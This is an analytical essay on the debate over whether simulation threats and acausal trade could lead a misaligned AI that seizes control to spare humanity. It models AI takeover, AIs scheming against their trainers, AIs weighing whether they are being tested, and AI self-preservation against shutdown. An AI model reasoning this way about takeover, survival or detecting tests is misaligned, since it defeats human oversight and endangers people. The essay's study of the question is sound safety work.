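Matolcsi replied that no single civilization has to reward them all. He assumed that reality contains many branches, the parallel worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In each branch where humans survive, they could pick one AI at random and deal only with that one. A particular AI would take over in about one in 2<sup>100</sup> of the branches where humans lose, and would receive an offer in about the same fraction of the branches where humans win. This fraction multiplies both what the AI gives up by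 showing mercy and what it gains in return, so it does not affect which is larger.

In a more technical version of this worry, Soares doubted that survivors could concentrate their simulations on the AIs that physics really produces, rather than spreading them across a much larger set of AIs that merely look plausible. He conceded that this argument was wrong after a private discussion with Matolcsi.

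He has another argument, which the random draw does not address. If survivors in recently split branches are as rare as he suspects, humanity would have to rely on survivors in branches that split off long ago. They would have many lost populations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. If they divided a fixed budget among all these populations, each AI would receive a smaller reward or be less likely to receive one. In the formula, either *R* or *f* falls, while what the AI gives up by showing mercy stays the same.

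### Which demands conflict

A rival simulator's demand can affect the humans in different ways:

- **Opposite demands.** The simulator pays only if the AI does not spare the humans. The AI cannot satisfy both this simulator and a friendly one.
- **Unrelated but compatible demands.** The simulator wants something that the AI can provide while leaving the Earth alone, such as a few planets' worth of corkscrews.
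- **Unrelated demands that compete for the same resources.** The simulator has no wish to harm anyone, but it wants the Earth's own matter for its obelisks, or wants the AI to turn the whole planet into a factory for launching probes.

A simulator that rewards the AI only if it uses up the Earth belongs in *h*, even if the simulator has never considered the humans, because the AI loses the reward by sparing them. A simulator whose demand is compatible with sparing the humans counts as indifferent, because the AI can spare them and still collect the full reward.

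Most unrelated demands ought to be compatible with sparing humans, because humans need so little. Suppose a simulator wants obelisks and rewards the AI in proportion to how much of the reachable universe it sets aside for them. Matolcsi estimates that even if sparing humans delayed the AI by a year, it would lose at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe. Out of a reward of ten planets, the obelisk simulator would therefore withhold no more than a ten-millionth of a planet (author's arithmetic). The AI could also satisfy a thousand simulators that each wanted a planet for a different purpose, provided they did not all want the same one.

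Simulators with an interest in other animals would be easy to satisfy too. One commenter suggested that anyone who takes these arguments seriously should avoid offending a "Corvid-god", a powerful civilization descended from crows in some other history. Such a civilization might well reward an AI for protecting crows. Since crows and humans live on the same planet, an AI could protect both, unless the crows' descendants object to how humans treat crows.

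Another commenter wondered whether an AI facing many possible simulators would adopt the one goal that satisfies as many of them as possible. Matolcsi allowed that AIs might make such bargains, for example by producing objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews. He did not think this would affect the deal about the Earth, because humans are asking for a particular place and the AI can make its corkscrew-shaped paperclips anywhere else.

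Some demands conflict with mercy even though they require no territory. A simulator might reward the AI only for ignoring every other simulator, like the jealous god in the debate over Pascal's wager. Demands may also conflict over timing. Matolcsi's simulators want the AI to bind itself to protect humans before it investigates whether its world is real, but a simulator studying how AIs reason might want it to investigate first. The AI could not satisfy both, however many planets it had. Simulators that insist on getting every last rock would also be a problem, but the AI should presumably consider such a strict demand less likely than a general liking for obelisks, because it is more specific.

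The AI may also find a compromise that is worse for the humans than mercy. Matolcsi says he would still give two planets to an AI that killed everyone physically but saved their minds and ran them in a virtual environment, provided that the copies had experiences like those of the originals. If scanning took almost no resources and hostile simulators wanted only the Earth's matter, the AI could scan everyone, use up the planet and qualify for a reward from either kind of simulator. With *f* at 0.2, scanning has an expected gain of 0.4 planets over killing everyone without a scan. Full mercy is still better in the top row of the table, where it gains a whole planet. Once *h* rises above 0.11, scanning is the better choice, although mercy remains better than killing everyone without a scan until *h* reaches 0.15. A moderate number of rivals could therefore lead the AI to destroy the humans'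 planet and bodies while still leaving it a reason to preserve them in some form.

### Offers from parties who simulate nobody

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares gave an example of outbidding through acausal trade, without simulators. He imagined a second misaligned AI that wants staples, in another branch where humans also failed. It would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the first AI turned its last planet into staples. Soares told Matolcsi that most of the competing offers probably do not come from simulators, so a count of possible simulators would not include them.

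Such an offer leaves *f* and *h* unchanged and raises *c*. So far, *c* has been one planet because that is what the Earth is worth to an AI that turns it into paperclips. If someone else will give the AI two planets' worth of paperclips for the Earth, it gives up two planets by sparing the humans. With the other values in the table's top row, the net gain from mercy then falls from 1 to 0.5. An offer of three planets would reduce it to zero, and an offer of four would make it −0.5. Deterrence could therefore fail even if the AI were certain that no hostile simulator existed.

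These figures assume that the AI cares as much about paperclips in the other branch as about those in its own. It might instead weight each branch by its "thickness", roughly the branch's share of reality. Soares's staple maker says that its branch is thicker than the human one. If humans offer ten planets and the staple maker offers two, the AI gains more from the second offer only if the staple maker's branch is more than five times as thick as the human one (author's arithmetic).

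The staple maker's reason for making the offer is less clear. Suppose both AIs value every planet equally and weight the branches by thickness in the same way. The paperclip maker gains from the trade only if two planets in the staple maker's branch count for more than one in its own, and the staple maker gains only if they count for less, so at least one of them would refuse (author's arithmetic). For both to gain, they must differ in some other way. Perhaps the staple maker wants at least a few staples in every branch and cares much less about having more in its own, or perhaps staples are easier to make in the paperclip maker's world.

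Matolcsi says he would give up a whole galaxy in a world where humans win to keep the Earth in a world where they lose. He thinks few AIs would feel this way about anything in our world, since they have nothing here that they already want to protect, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would never give up several planets to get one. He concludes that humanity would be hard to outbid "for Earth in particular". The staple maker also has no reason to prefer the Earth to Mars, so unless it is willing to buy every planet the first AI owns, the first AI can sell it a different one and still spare the humans.

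Soares's argument is stronger for buyers who want the humans themselves. He thinks that aliens in our own universe are more likely than distant simulators to pay for what is left of humanity, and that the AI might sell them recordings of human brains. Some buyers might be kind, and others might have purposes that people would hate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, pointed out that a recording can be copied for almost nothing, so one buyer's purchase does not stop another from getting the same minds. That weakens the idea that a strange buyer would outbid a kind one. It does not protect anyone's body, because an AI that expects to sell recordings has a reason to scan people and can still use the planet they live on.

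### The price of sparing humans

The usual reply to the threat of outbidding is that humans can offer much more than the AI needs. Greenblatt suggested that one part in 100 million of the AI's expected resources should be enough to keep it from killing them. Soares accepted the general form of this calculation. If humanity survives in one part in *X* of reality and offers one part in *Y* of its universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe exceeds the resources needed to preserve the humans. He then asked how many better offers the AI would receive, and guessed that the human one would have little effect.

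In a reply to Soares, Greenblatt supposed that evolved life controls about 1 percent of reality and would spend a millionth of its resources on saving other species from their AIs. That makes *X* 100 and *Y* one million, so the offer is worth one part in 100 million of a universe. If sparing humans means giving up only a planet, the offer is far more than enough and leaves plenty of room to beat a competing bid. But one part in 100 million is also Matolcsi's upper limit for what an AI would lose from a year's delay (author's comparison). If sparing humans delayed the AI by a year and the loss reached that limit, the offer would only just cover it, and almost any competing bid could defeat the offer.

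Greenblatt expects that humans would have to offer an AI much more to change how it takes over than to change only what it does once it is nearly in control. Strong competition between AIs would also raise the amount needed, because a short delay could then make an AI lose the whole contest.

More ambitious demands, such as Matolcsi's request that an AI that wants to survive hand over power to an aligned successor, are much easier to outbid. Greenblatt objected that if an AI will give up nearly everything it owns because of simulations, many other parties will run simulations to get the same resources, and their competing offers will leave the simulators with hardly any gain. Matolcsi agreed that this part of his proposal would probably fail, though he had some hope that humans would be the first simulators the AI thought of. The request for one planet does not depend on being first. Greenblatt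 also noted that if other civilizations end up with the AI's resources, humans can still try to trade with them.

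## Who would simulate an AI takeover, and what they would reward

Whether friendly simulators are more likely than hostile ones depends on who would want to simulate an AI takeover, and why. Simulators who are interested in a takeover can influence the AI only if they are also willing to reward it afterwards, and only if the reward depends on what it did to the humans. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* argued that simulators already have to spend resources on running the simulation and on treating its inhabitants decently once it ends, so they will add a reward only if it changes someone's conduct enough to justify the extra resources.

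### Human descendants who solved alignment

Humans who survive the arrival of advanced AI have the clearest motive to simulate a takeover, because some of them may remember being afraid of AI. Matolcsi expects the survivors to include people who lived in 2024, worried that an AI would kill their families, and wished for a commitment that would protect them. He was replying to a commenter who wanted to avoid offending a civilization descended from crows. No crow 50 million years ago feared losing a war to the primates, so that civilization would have no such memory to act on.

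Matolcsi would double the usual reward of ten planets if the AI not only let humanity survive but also improved life on Earth in ways that its inhabitants did not really object to, such as ending animal suffering. He would also reward an AI that could have schemed against humans but chose to let them train it into alignment. Since training would erase the AI's original values, the simulators would save a copy from before that point and reward it at least as much as an AI that took over and handed power to an aligned successor. Otherwise, the offer would give AIs a reason to attempt a takeover.

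The AI would not need to know the exact terms. Matolcsi compares its task to predicting which actions humans would approve of, which it practised throughout training. The new task is harder because the AI has never dealt with these particular judges, but he does not think it is extremely hard.

It is less certain that the survivors would give up planets for this trade. Soares guessed that they would keep them, because people have more fun together than apart, making one big universe more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that many people already think the trade is obviously worthwhile and could make it with their own share. It would fail only if everyone came to agree with Soares or if the majority stopped the rest from trading, and Matolcsi doesn't think either future sounds very good.

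Some AIs would also be hard to reward. If an AI wanted to do something terrible with its ten planets, the simulators would have to negotiate a substitute. Matolcsi's example is an AI that loves fox hunting and might accept 30 planets stocked with robot foxes instead. He concedes that no compromise may be possible with some AIs, and that such an AI might destroy the Earth even if it believed in the simulators.

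### Other evolved civilizations

Aliens might spend resources on human survival out of kindness or as a form of insurance. In Greenblatt's version of the insurance argument, species that do not yet know whether they will control their own AIs would each promise a small part of their future resources to rescue the others if they succeed, in return for the same promise. Soares answered that a competent civilization could see that humanity was a bad risk. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour, whom nobody would accept into a cancer insurance pool, although some people may still give him money out of kindness.

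Soares therefore thinks any rescue would depend more on what the aliens happen to like than on an agreement. He noticed that people who say they would rescue aliens from a misaligned AI do not usually add "but only if the aliens would have done the same for us". They want to help because of their own values, and other species will have different ones. He expects the result to be "weird rather than nice".

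These civilizations may not need a computer simulation. In his private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares accepted that they could watch for intelligent species evolving in their own territory and wait until one was about to launch a misaligned AI. If they stayed hidden, they could reward the AI with two stars for giving one to its creators. But as Soares pointed out, they could get the same result by revealing themselves, buying the creators from the AI for one star, and giving the creators another. An AI that expects such buyers has a reason to keep the humans, or at least a record of them, even if it is certain its world is real.

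Matolcsi would still run simulations, because an AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within reach. Kind aliens could plausibly be among the friendly simulators, but the AI knows much less about what they want than about what humans want.

### Misaligned AIs that won elsewhere

A misaligned AI that has already conquered its surroundings might simulate takeovers to learn about its own origin or to find out what other AIs value. Anyone who hopes to trade with AIs they cannot contact has to estimate what those AIs want, and Matolcsi thinks the easy way is to simulate how humans create them. He was describing what humans would do, but a paperclip-making AI looking for trading partners could use the same method.

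Simulators who sample values in this way need to see what an AI does when nobody is rewarding it, so they have no reason to reward it for either sparing humans or killing them. They might still care whether it is trustworthy. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tries to persuade a hostile AI to spare humans, partly by arguing that other AIs may trust it less in future deals if they see it turn on its creators. This is possible, but AIs that trade with equals may not care how one of them treats a much weaker species.

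A commenter on Matolcsi's post asked why a paperclip maker would not copy the humans' plan and reward young AIs for rewriting themselves to want paperclips. It would face the same difficulties as Soares's staple maker. The trade is hard to make profitable for an AI that values every planet equally, and any other planet would do as well as the Earth. Most simulators of this kind would therefore be indifferent. A victorious AI that simulates its younger self has the more specific purpose of changing what its younger self believes.

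### Researchers and entertainers

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that advanced simulations would be extremely valuable for studying what would have happened if history had gone differently. A researcher who wants to know what caused the First World War has to run very many simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends, while someone who only wants to experience the war needs one or a few. Since people today use simulations for both purposes, Greene starts by assuming that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment.

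The creation of the first AI would be an obvious subject for such research. Turchin expects superintelligent AIs to simulate it many times to see how it can go wrong, and perhaps to calculate how often each type of AI arises in the universe. That could help explain why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

Researchers have little reason to reward their subjects. Their results are useful only if the subjects behave as they would in reality, so Greene thinks the researchers might switch off a troublesome simulation instead of altering it. One likely problem is that the simulated civilization starts running its own simulations and uses too much of the real computer's capacity. An AI that has just taken over a planet and is building as much hardware as it can would presumably cause the same problem. The researchers would then switch off the simulation whether or not the AI had spared anyone, which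 makes them indifferent simulators.

Turchin suggests that even research simulations might give an AI a reason for restraint. If researchers end each run once they have identified the failure, an AI that wants to keep existing should avoid obvious failures, such as covering the universe with paperclips. But researchers might count the takeover itself as the failure, and then sparing humans afterward would not keep the simulation running. Others might let it continue because they are curious about what happens next. Entertainers might prefer a war to a quiet truce. In any case, a longer run is a small reward for an AI that wants real planets.

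### Simulators who test AIs before using them

Turchin argues that an AI in a simulation should take seriously the possibility that someone is testing how it treats its creators. Part of the argument is that simulators can save computation by modelling one character in detail and everyone else crudely, so an AI that notices its own rich stream of thought should suspect that it is the central character. If it is, the simulators are interested in the AI rather than in something like bird populations at the time of its creation.

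He gives several reasons why they would test for benevolence:

- **Safety testing.** Developers test AIs before using them, and the most basic safety requirement is that an AI does not kill its creators.
- **Successors.** An AI that improves itself by building new versions becomes a creator too, and needs to know that they will not turn against it. If a new version does not know who its creators are, its kindness cannot depend on who they happen to be.
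- **Decision-making.** Simulators may give an AI an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, to see whether its way of making decisions is safe even then.

For the last test, Turchin compares the AI to Parfit's hitchhiker, a stranded traveller who promises to pay a driver for rescuing him from the desert but could break that promise once he reaches town. The AI owes its existence to humans and can return the favour only after they can no longer force it to.

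Turchin gives a probability of 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is mainly about violence towards its creators. The product is 0.005, which he regards as a minimum. He estimates that kindness to humans would use less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so the expected benefit is at least 5,000 times what the AI gives up.

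This calculation leaves out tests that reward violence. Suppose the AI values surviving a test as much as everything it could win in base reality, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to being in base reality. With Turchin's other figures, mercy remains worthwhile until the chance of a test that rewards killing humans reaches 0.0049995 (author's arithmetic). Because the AI gives up so little by showing mercy, its choice depends almost entirely on whether tests that reward benevolence are more likely than tests that reward killing humans.

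Turchin reports an objection that Donald Hobson made to an early version of the paper: if an AI cares only about the real world and nothing it does in a simulation can affect that world, it should act as though it were not in a simulation. Turchin replies that aliens or another AI might be watching in the real world, or keeping the Earth as a kind of zoo. He adds that if designers test an AI before releasing a copy, its conduct in the test determines whether the copy ever exists. This is his best reply, because it shows how the AI's conduct in a simulation could affect what it cares about in the real world.

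But it does not help with every test on his list. If the simulators gave the AI an arbitrary goal only to study its decisions, they would presumably release a version with a different goal, and a paperclip maker gains nothing from that. In an ordinary safety test, an AI that has taken over the world may already have failed. A misaligned AI testing its successor might care whether the successor is loyal to it, and not whether the successor spares simulated humanity.

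Simulators might also refuse to reward mercy that an AI shows only to earn a reward. Turchin says that a real test of morality must not give the AI proof of later punishment, since "only generous altruism is counted". An AI that read his message and spared humans to avoid being switched off would not be generous in this sense. If the testers could read its thoughts, they might reject it for the same reason that the Professor's God rejects people who believe out of self-interest. Simulators who want to protect humans in base reality don't need to be so strict, since Matolcsi's plan works just as well if the AI is entirely selfish.

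### The problem of too many simulators

Soares accepts that some copies of us are in simulations, but he sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to give an AI "extra resources in outer-reality for being nice to the monkeys". Matolcsi replies that the AI can work out who would care about this moment in history. The most obvious candidates are the civilizations that came out of it, whether human or AI, and he thinks the human ones have at least as good a reason to simulate Earth as the AI ones. He concludes that if the AI is in a simulation, the chance that the simulators are friendly should be at least as high as the chance that humanity wins.

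That conclusion also assumes that the victorious AIs don't run many more simulations than the victorious humans, and that the humans' simulations offer a reward. If half of the humans' simulations were historical research with no reward, the share of friendly simulators would be half as large, even if humans and AIs ran equal numbers of simulations per victory (author's arithmetic).

Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly so that a future AI could confirm that some humans really want to carry out the plan, from which it could infer that people in similar civilizations would too. None of the participants in the discussion promised to reward an AI for killing everyone, so the discussion provides no comparable evidence for hostile simulators.

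Another supporter of the plan thought that the number of possible simulators did not matter if the AI made decisions sensibly and valued resources roughly in proportion to their amount. The AI's choice would then depend on whether the total resources spent on rescuing species like ours exceeded the total given up by sparing them. This answers the worry about dilution, but it leaves out any resources that rival simulators would spend on rewarding the opposite choice.

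A separate forum debate was about what the simulators would reward. One participant argued that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight, so even a very small chance that it was being tested for mercy should be enough to make it leave the gap. A critic answered that the simulators might instead be testing whether the AI was willing to kill its creators, how well it designed solar collectors, or how faithfully it pursued its own goals. The first participant suggested tests that seemed to favour humans, such as whether the AI could trade with its creators or work without being noticed. The critic replied that it could trade with the humans and then kill them, or kill them without being noticed.

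The critic concluded that an AI that knows nothing about the outside world has no reason to think its simulators would rather see humanity preserved than destroyed. The defender objected that the same reasoning would make it pointless to ask what God wants, even for someone who knew that God existed. The defender also argued that simulations are less useful the more they differ from reality, so the AI's world should offer some clues about the world outside. The critic replied that this depends on what the simulations are for, and that people have made many of their most detailed simulations for entertainment.

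The critic is right that a plausible story about one friendly simulator does not settle the question. But the critic's first requirement, that a test of mercy be likelier than all the alternatives combined, was too strict. Many of the alternatives, like the simulator that wants obelisks, barely penalize mercy. In a test of solar collectors, the AI would lose only the sunlight that passes through the gap. The critic was right to later compare only the simulators whose rewards lead to human survival with those whose rewards lead to extinction. An AI with no evidence about either group would have no reason to accept even a small loss. But the young AI has some evidence, because it has read what humans want and what some of them have promised.

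Matolcsi is much less confident about what simulators want from people than about what they want from an AI. He thinks humans are probably in a simulation too, but his only guess about how to please its makers is to follow ordinary morality. He explains the difference by saying that a simulation like the one he proposes is a test of the AI. His confidence about the AI therefore depends on the simulation having been built around the AI's decision. Turchin allows that the simulation might instead be about the humans and what kind of AI they create.

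### Who would pay for human deaths

The defenders' best argument is that friendly simulators should outweigh hostile ones, because rewarding an AI for killing humans takes a special motive. Some parties want humans to live and would reward an AI for sparing them. Most others have no interest in humans and can get what they want without killing them.

The first step is well supported, since at least a few people have said they would provide the reward. The second step is reasonable for simulators that want paperclips or obelisks, because humans use so few resources, but it is weaker for AIs that have goals about people. Matolcsi thinks an AI trained on human data may well have strong preferences about what happens to humans, including ones we would hate. He raises this as a problem with the AI that his simulators would have to reward. But if such goals are common among young AIs, they should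 also be common among AIs that took over elsewhere, and some of those may run simulations. Those AIs could easily object to leaving humans free, even if they didn't want them dead.

Turchin argues that the choice is lopsided for a different reason. Extinction is irreversible, while an AI that spares humans can still kill them later if it finds a reason to. A commenter on Matolcsi's post made a similar point about waiting until the AI can run powerful simulations of its own. Waiting would let the AI learn more before choosing between friendly and hostile simulators, but it would not earn Matolcsi's reward, which requires the AI to commit before it investigates. The AI would also still face the early disadvantages of sparing humans.

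The third step, that a hostile simulator needs a special motive, is true of the examples in these debates, but some of the motives are not very strange. Greenblatt mentioned aliens who would spend a huge share of their wealth to perform rituals on a dying civilization, though he doubted that they would outbid everyone else. The critic in the solar-collector debate imagined a powerful AI that simulates many ways of getting rid of humanity and lets the best performer carry out its plan in reality. That AI would have a practical reason to reward killing. But an AI that still has to plan its takeover probably lacks the computing power to simulate a convincing Earth.

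An enemy of humanity's descendants might reward killing because those descendants care about the victims. It could threaten to reward AIs for killing humans in other worlds unless the descendants gave it something, and public statements about how much people would sacrifice to save the Earth would help it decide how much to demand. Matolcsi agreed with commenters that acausal trade might expose people to blackmail, and he reduced his commitment to a promise to support the plan if no serious new objection appears. Descendants who reliably refused such demands would leave the enemy nothing to gain from making them, but they could not deter an enemy who acted from spite.

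Some simulators might also want young AIs to ignore simulators. One commenter warned that attempts to fool young superintelligences would probably lead to retaliation from adult ones. Another said that an AI that gives in to such arguments would be destroyed as soon as others learned to exploit it. An adult AI that wanted other AIs to be harder to manipulate might therefore reward young ones that disregard Matolcsi's offer. The adult AI would not be hostile to humans, but a young AI that disregards the offer will consume the Earth if it has any use for it.

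This motive does not require hatred or unusual tastes, so it may be the most plausible reason for a simulator to be hostile. But it is a poor basis for an incentive, because an AI that ignores friendly simulators in the hope of a reward from a hostile one is still letting simulators influence it. If the hostile simulator rewards conduct alone, it rewards the AIs that are easiest to manipulate. If it checks their reasons and rewards only those that would have ignored simulators anyway, the prospect of a reward does not change any AI's decision.

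## Simulations run to change what an AI believes

A misaligned AI that has already won would also have a reason to simulate its own takeover. It might have preferred to conquer the universe without leaving humans a planet, so it could try to convince its younger self that ignoring them is safe. Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, described this possibility in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. In his scenario, the AI wipes out humanity, takes over the universe and then runs many counter-simulations in which copies of the young AI pursue their goals without interference. A young AI that expects this has less reason to think it is in a friendly simulation.

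### How many counter-simulations the AI needs

Let *p* now stand for the chance that humans win, and suppose that they run *s* simulations if they do. The AI wins with probability 1 − *p* and then runs *t* counter-simulations. After weighting each number by the chance that someone runs the simulations, the friendly share of all simulations is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

Suppose the AI wants to hold this share at some small number *q*. Setting the share equal to *q* and solving for *t* gives

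*t* = *s* × *p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* and *q* are both small, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* are close to 1, so the AI needs about *s* × *p*/*q* counter-simulations, which is Bushnaq's result. The algebra and the examples that follow are the author's.

If *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the AI needs about a tenth as many simulations as the humans run. If the humans run a million friendly simulations, the AI needs exactly 99,099 counter-simulations to lower the young AI's credence that it is in a friendly simulation from 99.9 percent to 1 percent. So few are enough because the AI wins 999 times for every human victory, which makes counter-simulations outnumber friendly ones by 99 to 1 overall.

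Humans also gain nothing in this contest if they make up for worse odds by running more simulations, as Matolcsi suggests a lucky civilization should. If their chance of winning were one in a million and they ran a billion simulations instead of a million, *ps* would be the same as before, and the AI would still need only about 100,000 simulations.

Bushnaq thinks each counter-simulation would take only a small fraction of the resources the AI gives up by sparing humans, because it can be short and crude as long as it fools a young AI. Another commenter thinks creating millions of copies would take more resources than leaving the humans ten planets, but neither gives figures.

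Crude simulations might not work at all. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could tell with great confidence that it had left any artificial environment humans had put it in. It would notice that reality was the first place that could explain everything it had ever seen. A footnote allows that a superintelligence might still worry a little about a larger simulation run by more advanced beings. If the young AI can see that its world is richer than any crude simulation, then crude simulations should not affect its credence that it is in a simulation. But a victorious AI has an advantage over humans in making a convincing simulation, since it may remember exactly what it saw when it was young.

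### From credence to payments

Bushnaq's formula shows how the AI could change its younger self's beliefs, but that may not change what the younger self does. Suppose the counter-simulations offer no reward for either choice. A copy in one of them gives up no real planet by sparing the humans and gains none by killing them. The victorious AI is then an indifferent simulator. Its simulations reduce the younger self's credence in friendly simulators and in base reality by the same proportion, so the ratio of the expected gain from mercy to the expected loss stays the same.

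To change the decision, the victorious AI has to reward copies that ignore the humans, which makes it a hostile simulator. Suppose it pays *S* planets in each counter-simulation, while friendly simulators pay *R* planets for mercy and mercy in base reality costs the AI *c* planets. The AI's credences in the three cases are proportional to *ps* for a friendly simulation, (1 − *p*)*t* for a counter-simulation and 1 − *p* for base reality. To turn these weights into credences, the AI divides each by the sum of all three. That sum cancels, and mercy is worthwhile when

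*p* × *sR* > (1 − *p*) × (*tS* + *c*).

The numbers of simulations now appear only in the products *sR* and *tS*, which are the total payments that each side offers. Writing *B* for the humans' budget and *A* for the AI's counter-payments gives

*pB* > (1 − *p*)(*A* + *c*).

An AI that maximizes expected resources therefore responds to the two totals, no matter how many simulations each side divides its total among. The table gives four examples in which *p* is 0.001 and the AI gives up one planet if it shows mercy.

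| Friendly simulations | Counter-simulations | Credence in a friendly simulator | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, paying 10 planets each | none | 99.9% | spare the humans |
| 1, paying 10 million planets | none | 0.1% | spare the humans |
| 1 million, paying 10 planets each | 99,099, paying nothing | 1% | spare the humans |
| 1 million, paying 10 planets each | 1,010, paying 10 planets each | 50% | ignore the humans |

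In every row, the humans' offer is worth 10,000 planets after weighting by their chance of winning. In the first three rows, the other side of the inequality is just under one planet, so the AI should spare the humans even when it is 99 percent sure that its simulator is not friendly. In the last row, the AI's counter-payments come to 10,100 planets, so it should ignore the humans, even though it considers a friendly simulator about 50 times as likely as in the row above.

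If the AI makes no counter-payments, the humans' budget has to exceed roughly *c*/*p*, which matches Bushnaq's estimate. At a *p* of 0.001, the humans need 999 planets if mercy means giving up one planet. If mercy instead delays the AI by a year, and it loses one part in 100 million of the reachable universe as a result, they need about one part in 100,000 of everything they own. Bushnaq warned that this could be a lot of material for future humanity to burn.

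Counter-payments make the contest much more one-sided. At the same odds, humans have to commit 999 more planets for every additional planet the AI commits. If each side were willing to give up its whole universe, humans could prevail only if they were more likely than the AI to win.

### Whether the simulations are needed

Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would ever be necessary. He expected an AI with a good decision theory to act in whatever way is compatible with the most paperclips. Which action that is depends on the AI's chance of winning and on how many extra paperclips the humans would provide if they won, not on how often anyone simulates the AI.

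Bushnaq compared the situation to a fight over a chocolate pie. If Alice would beat Bob with probability 1 − *p*, they might instead agree to give Bob about *p* of the pie. Bob cannot get a larger share by saying he would create many simulations of Alice if he won. Bushnaq had no idea whether humanity's share would be enough to keep it alive for an hour, a year or a billion years.

Greenblatt replied to this worry by estimating that one part in 100 million of the AI's resources would be enough. If *p* is 0.001, Bob's share is 100,000 times larger than that (author's arithmetic). Matolcsi agreed that he was offering only a slice of the share humans would already have. This answers the worry about an hour or a year, unless *p* is extremely small or another party wants the same resources.

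Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Matolcsi's post appeared, thought that simulating the AI millions of times would not work and was "mostly a distraction". He saw the acausal trade as the valuable part of the post. Each party would still need to predict the other, perhaps by simulating it, but the trade would not depend on convincing the AI that it was probably in a simulation.

Soares made the same point with more extreme numbers. Suppose humanity survives in only a billionth of reality, but the survivors simulate the AI a trillion times. By simple counting, the AI is then a thousand times as likely to be in a simulation as in base reality. Soares argued that if the AI cares about the total amount of matter in its preferred shape, it would still do better to seize the universe in front of it than to accept a small reward in a billionth of reality.

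Soares had assumed that the humans were asking for the whole universe. He withdrew his conclusion when Greenblatt pointed out that they wanted only one planet, but maintained that the number of simulations made no difference. In his example, if each of the trillion simulations yields ten planets, the offer is worth 10,000 planets after weighting by a billionth. That is far more than the one planet the AI gives up, but far less than a universe. A single reward of ten trillion planets would have the same effect (author's arithmetic).

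Matolcsi accepted this for an ideal agent, but thought his critics were too confident that the first AI to take over would be one. Their arguments assume an AI that follows something like updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to adopt the policy that would have looked best before it learned where it was. Matolcsi thought the AI might follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an act would cause. Sparing humans would not cause a reward if they had only predicted the AI's choice, but it would if the AI were in a simulation. He also thought it about 50 percent likely that humans would need some kind of simulation just to find out what AIs value and which would leave humans alive.

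These are reasons to run some simulations, but not necessarily a million. An AI that follows causal decision theory can still multiply each possible reward by its probability, and then the total budget matters rather than the number of simulations. A large number of simulations is more useful with an AI that has little use for more than ten planets, or one that considers only whether it is probably in a friendly simulation.

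The second kind of AI would be easy to influence, but the influence would be hard to maintain. In the third row of the table, its credence in a friendly simulator falls to 1 percent, so it would ignore the humans even though nobody had offered it a reward for doing so. So although spreading the reward over a million simulations works on this AI, counter-simulations that offer no reward could undo the effect.

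### What a victorious AI can offer its younger self

Matolcsi's main reply to Bushnaq was that the AI would lose more by rewarding the copies that cooperate than by running the counter-simulations. His point about outbidding applies here too, since an AI that values every planet equally would not give up several to keep one. In the last row of the table, it would have to give up 10,100 planets to keep one.

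If the AI refuses to spend more on counter-payments than the Earth is worth to it, *A* is at most *c*. The humans then need at most twice the budget they would need without counter-payments, or 1,998 planets instead of 999 (author's arithmetic). Bushnaq's contest is much less frightening for humans if the AI, though the favourite, has so little reason to spend.

Neither of them mentioned a further difficulty. Suppose the victorious AI wants only paperclips and offers 1,000 planets to any copy that ignores the humans. If a copy accepts, it fills those planets with paperclips. If it spares the humans instead, the victorious AI fills the planets with paperclips itself. The number of paperclips is the same either way, so a copy that cares about paperclips wherever they are has no reason to want the planets, and *A* is effectively zero however large the offer is.

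The victorious AI could try to make the copy's choice matter by promising to leave the planets empty if the copy showed mercy. But it would then be threatening to destroy something it values to save a single planet. It also has no clear reason to want its younger self to refuse the humans' offer. If the offer is large enough to satisfy the inequality, accepting it leads to more expected paperclips across all possible outcomes, which is what the AI wanted.

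An AI that later found itself in base reality might regret having given up the Earth. But by then it would have either used the planet or changed its code to protect the people there, and rewarding copies of its younger self could not get the planet back. The young AI would have to expect its older self to reward them even though doing so no longer served any purpose, just as it has to expect human survivors to keep a promise after the danger has passed.

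The AI may find that hard to judge. Greenblatt noted that it may not yet be very good at predicting distant trading partners during and just after the takeover, when mercy requires the greatest sacrifice. It might understand its own goals better than it understands human descendants, but it would still have to guess what it would do with a universe.

Counter-simulations are more of a threat to deterrence when the AI cares about its own survival. A copy that fears being switched off cares who is simulating it, even if the total number of paperclips stays the same. The victorious AI can also reward the copy by letting it keep running, which takes few resources.

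Matolcsi foresaw something like this in his post. He imagined an AI that conquers the universe, simulates its own early life many times and grants every copy eternal life. He admitted he did not know how to reason about this strategy, and thought such an AI might prefer it to handing power to a successor aligned with humans. He still argued that the AI should spare the humans, because doing so would take few resources and would improve its chances if its simulators are human.

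His survival odds for this kind of AI are 100 percent for handing over power, 50 percent for mercy alone and at most 25 percent for needless harm. Suppose the young AI has a credence of 1 percent in a friendly simulator, as in the third row of the table, and its older self lets every copy survive. Sparing the humans then gives it a 99.5 percent chance of survival, and harming them gives it at most 99.25 percent (author's arithmetic). Mercy is still better than harm, but handing over the universe would add at most half a percentage point to the AI's chance of survival.

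The result changes if the victorious AI switches off copies that spare the humans. The young AI then does better by harming the humans once counter-simulations are more than a quarter as likely as friendly ones. With *p* at 0.001 and a million friendly simulations, 251 counter-simulations would be enough (author's arithmetic). The number of simulations matters here because each copy cares about its own life, and a victor cannot combine many small chances of survival into one large reward.

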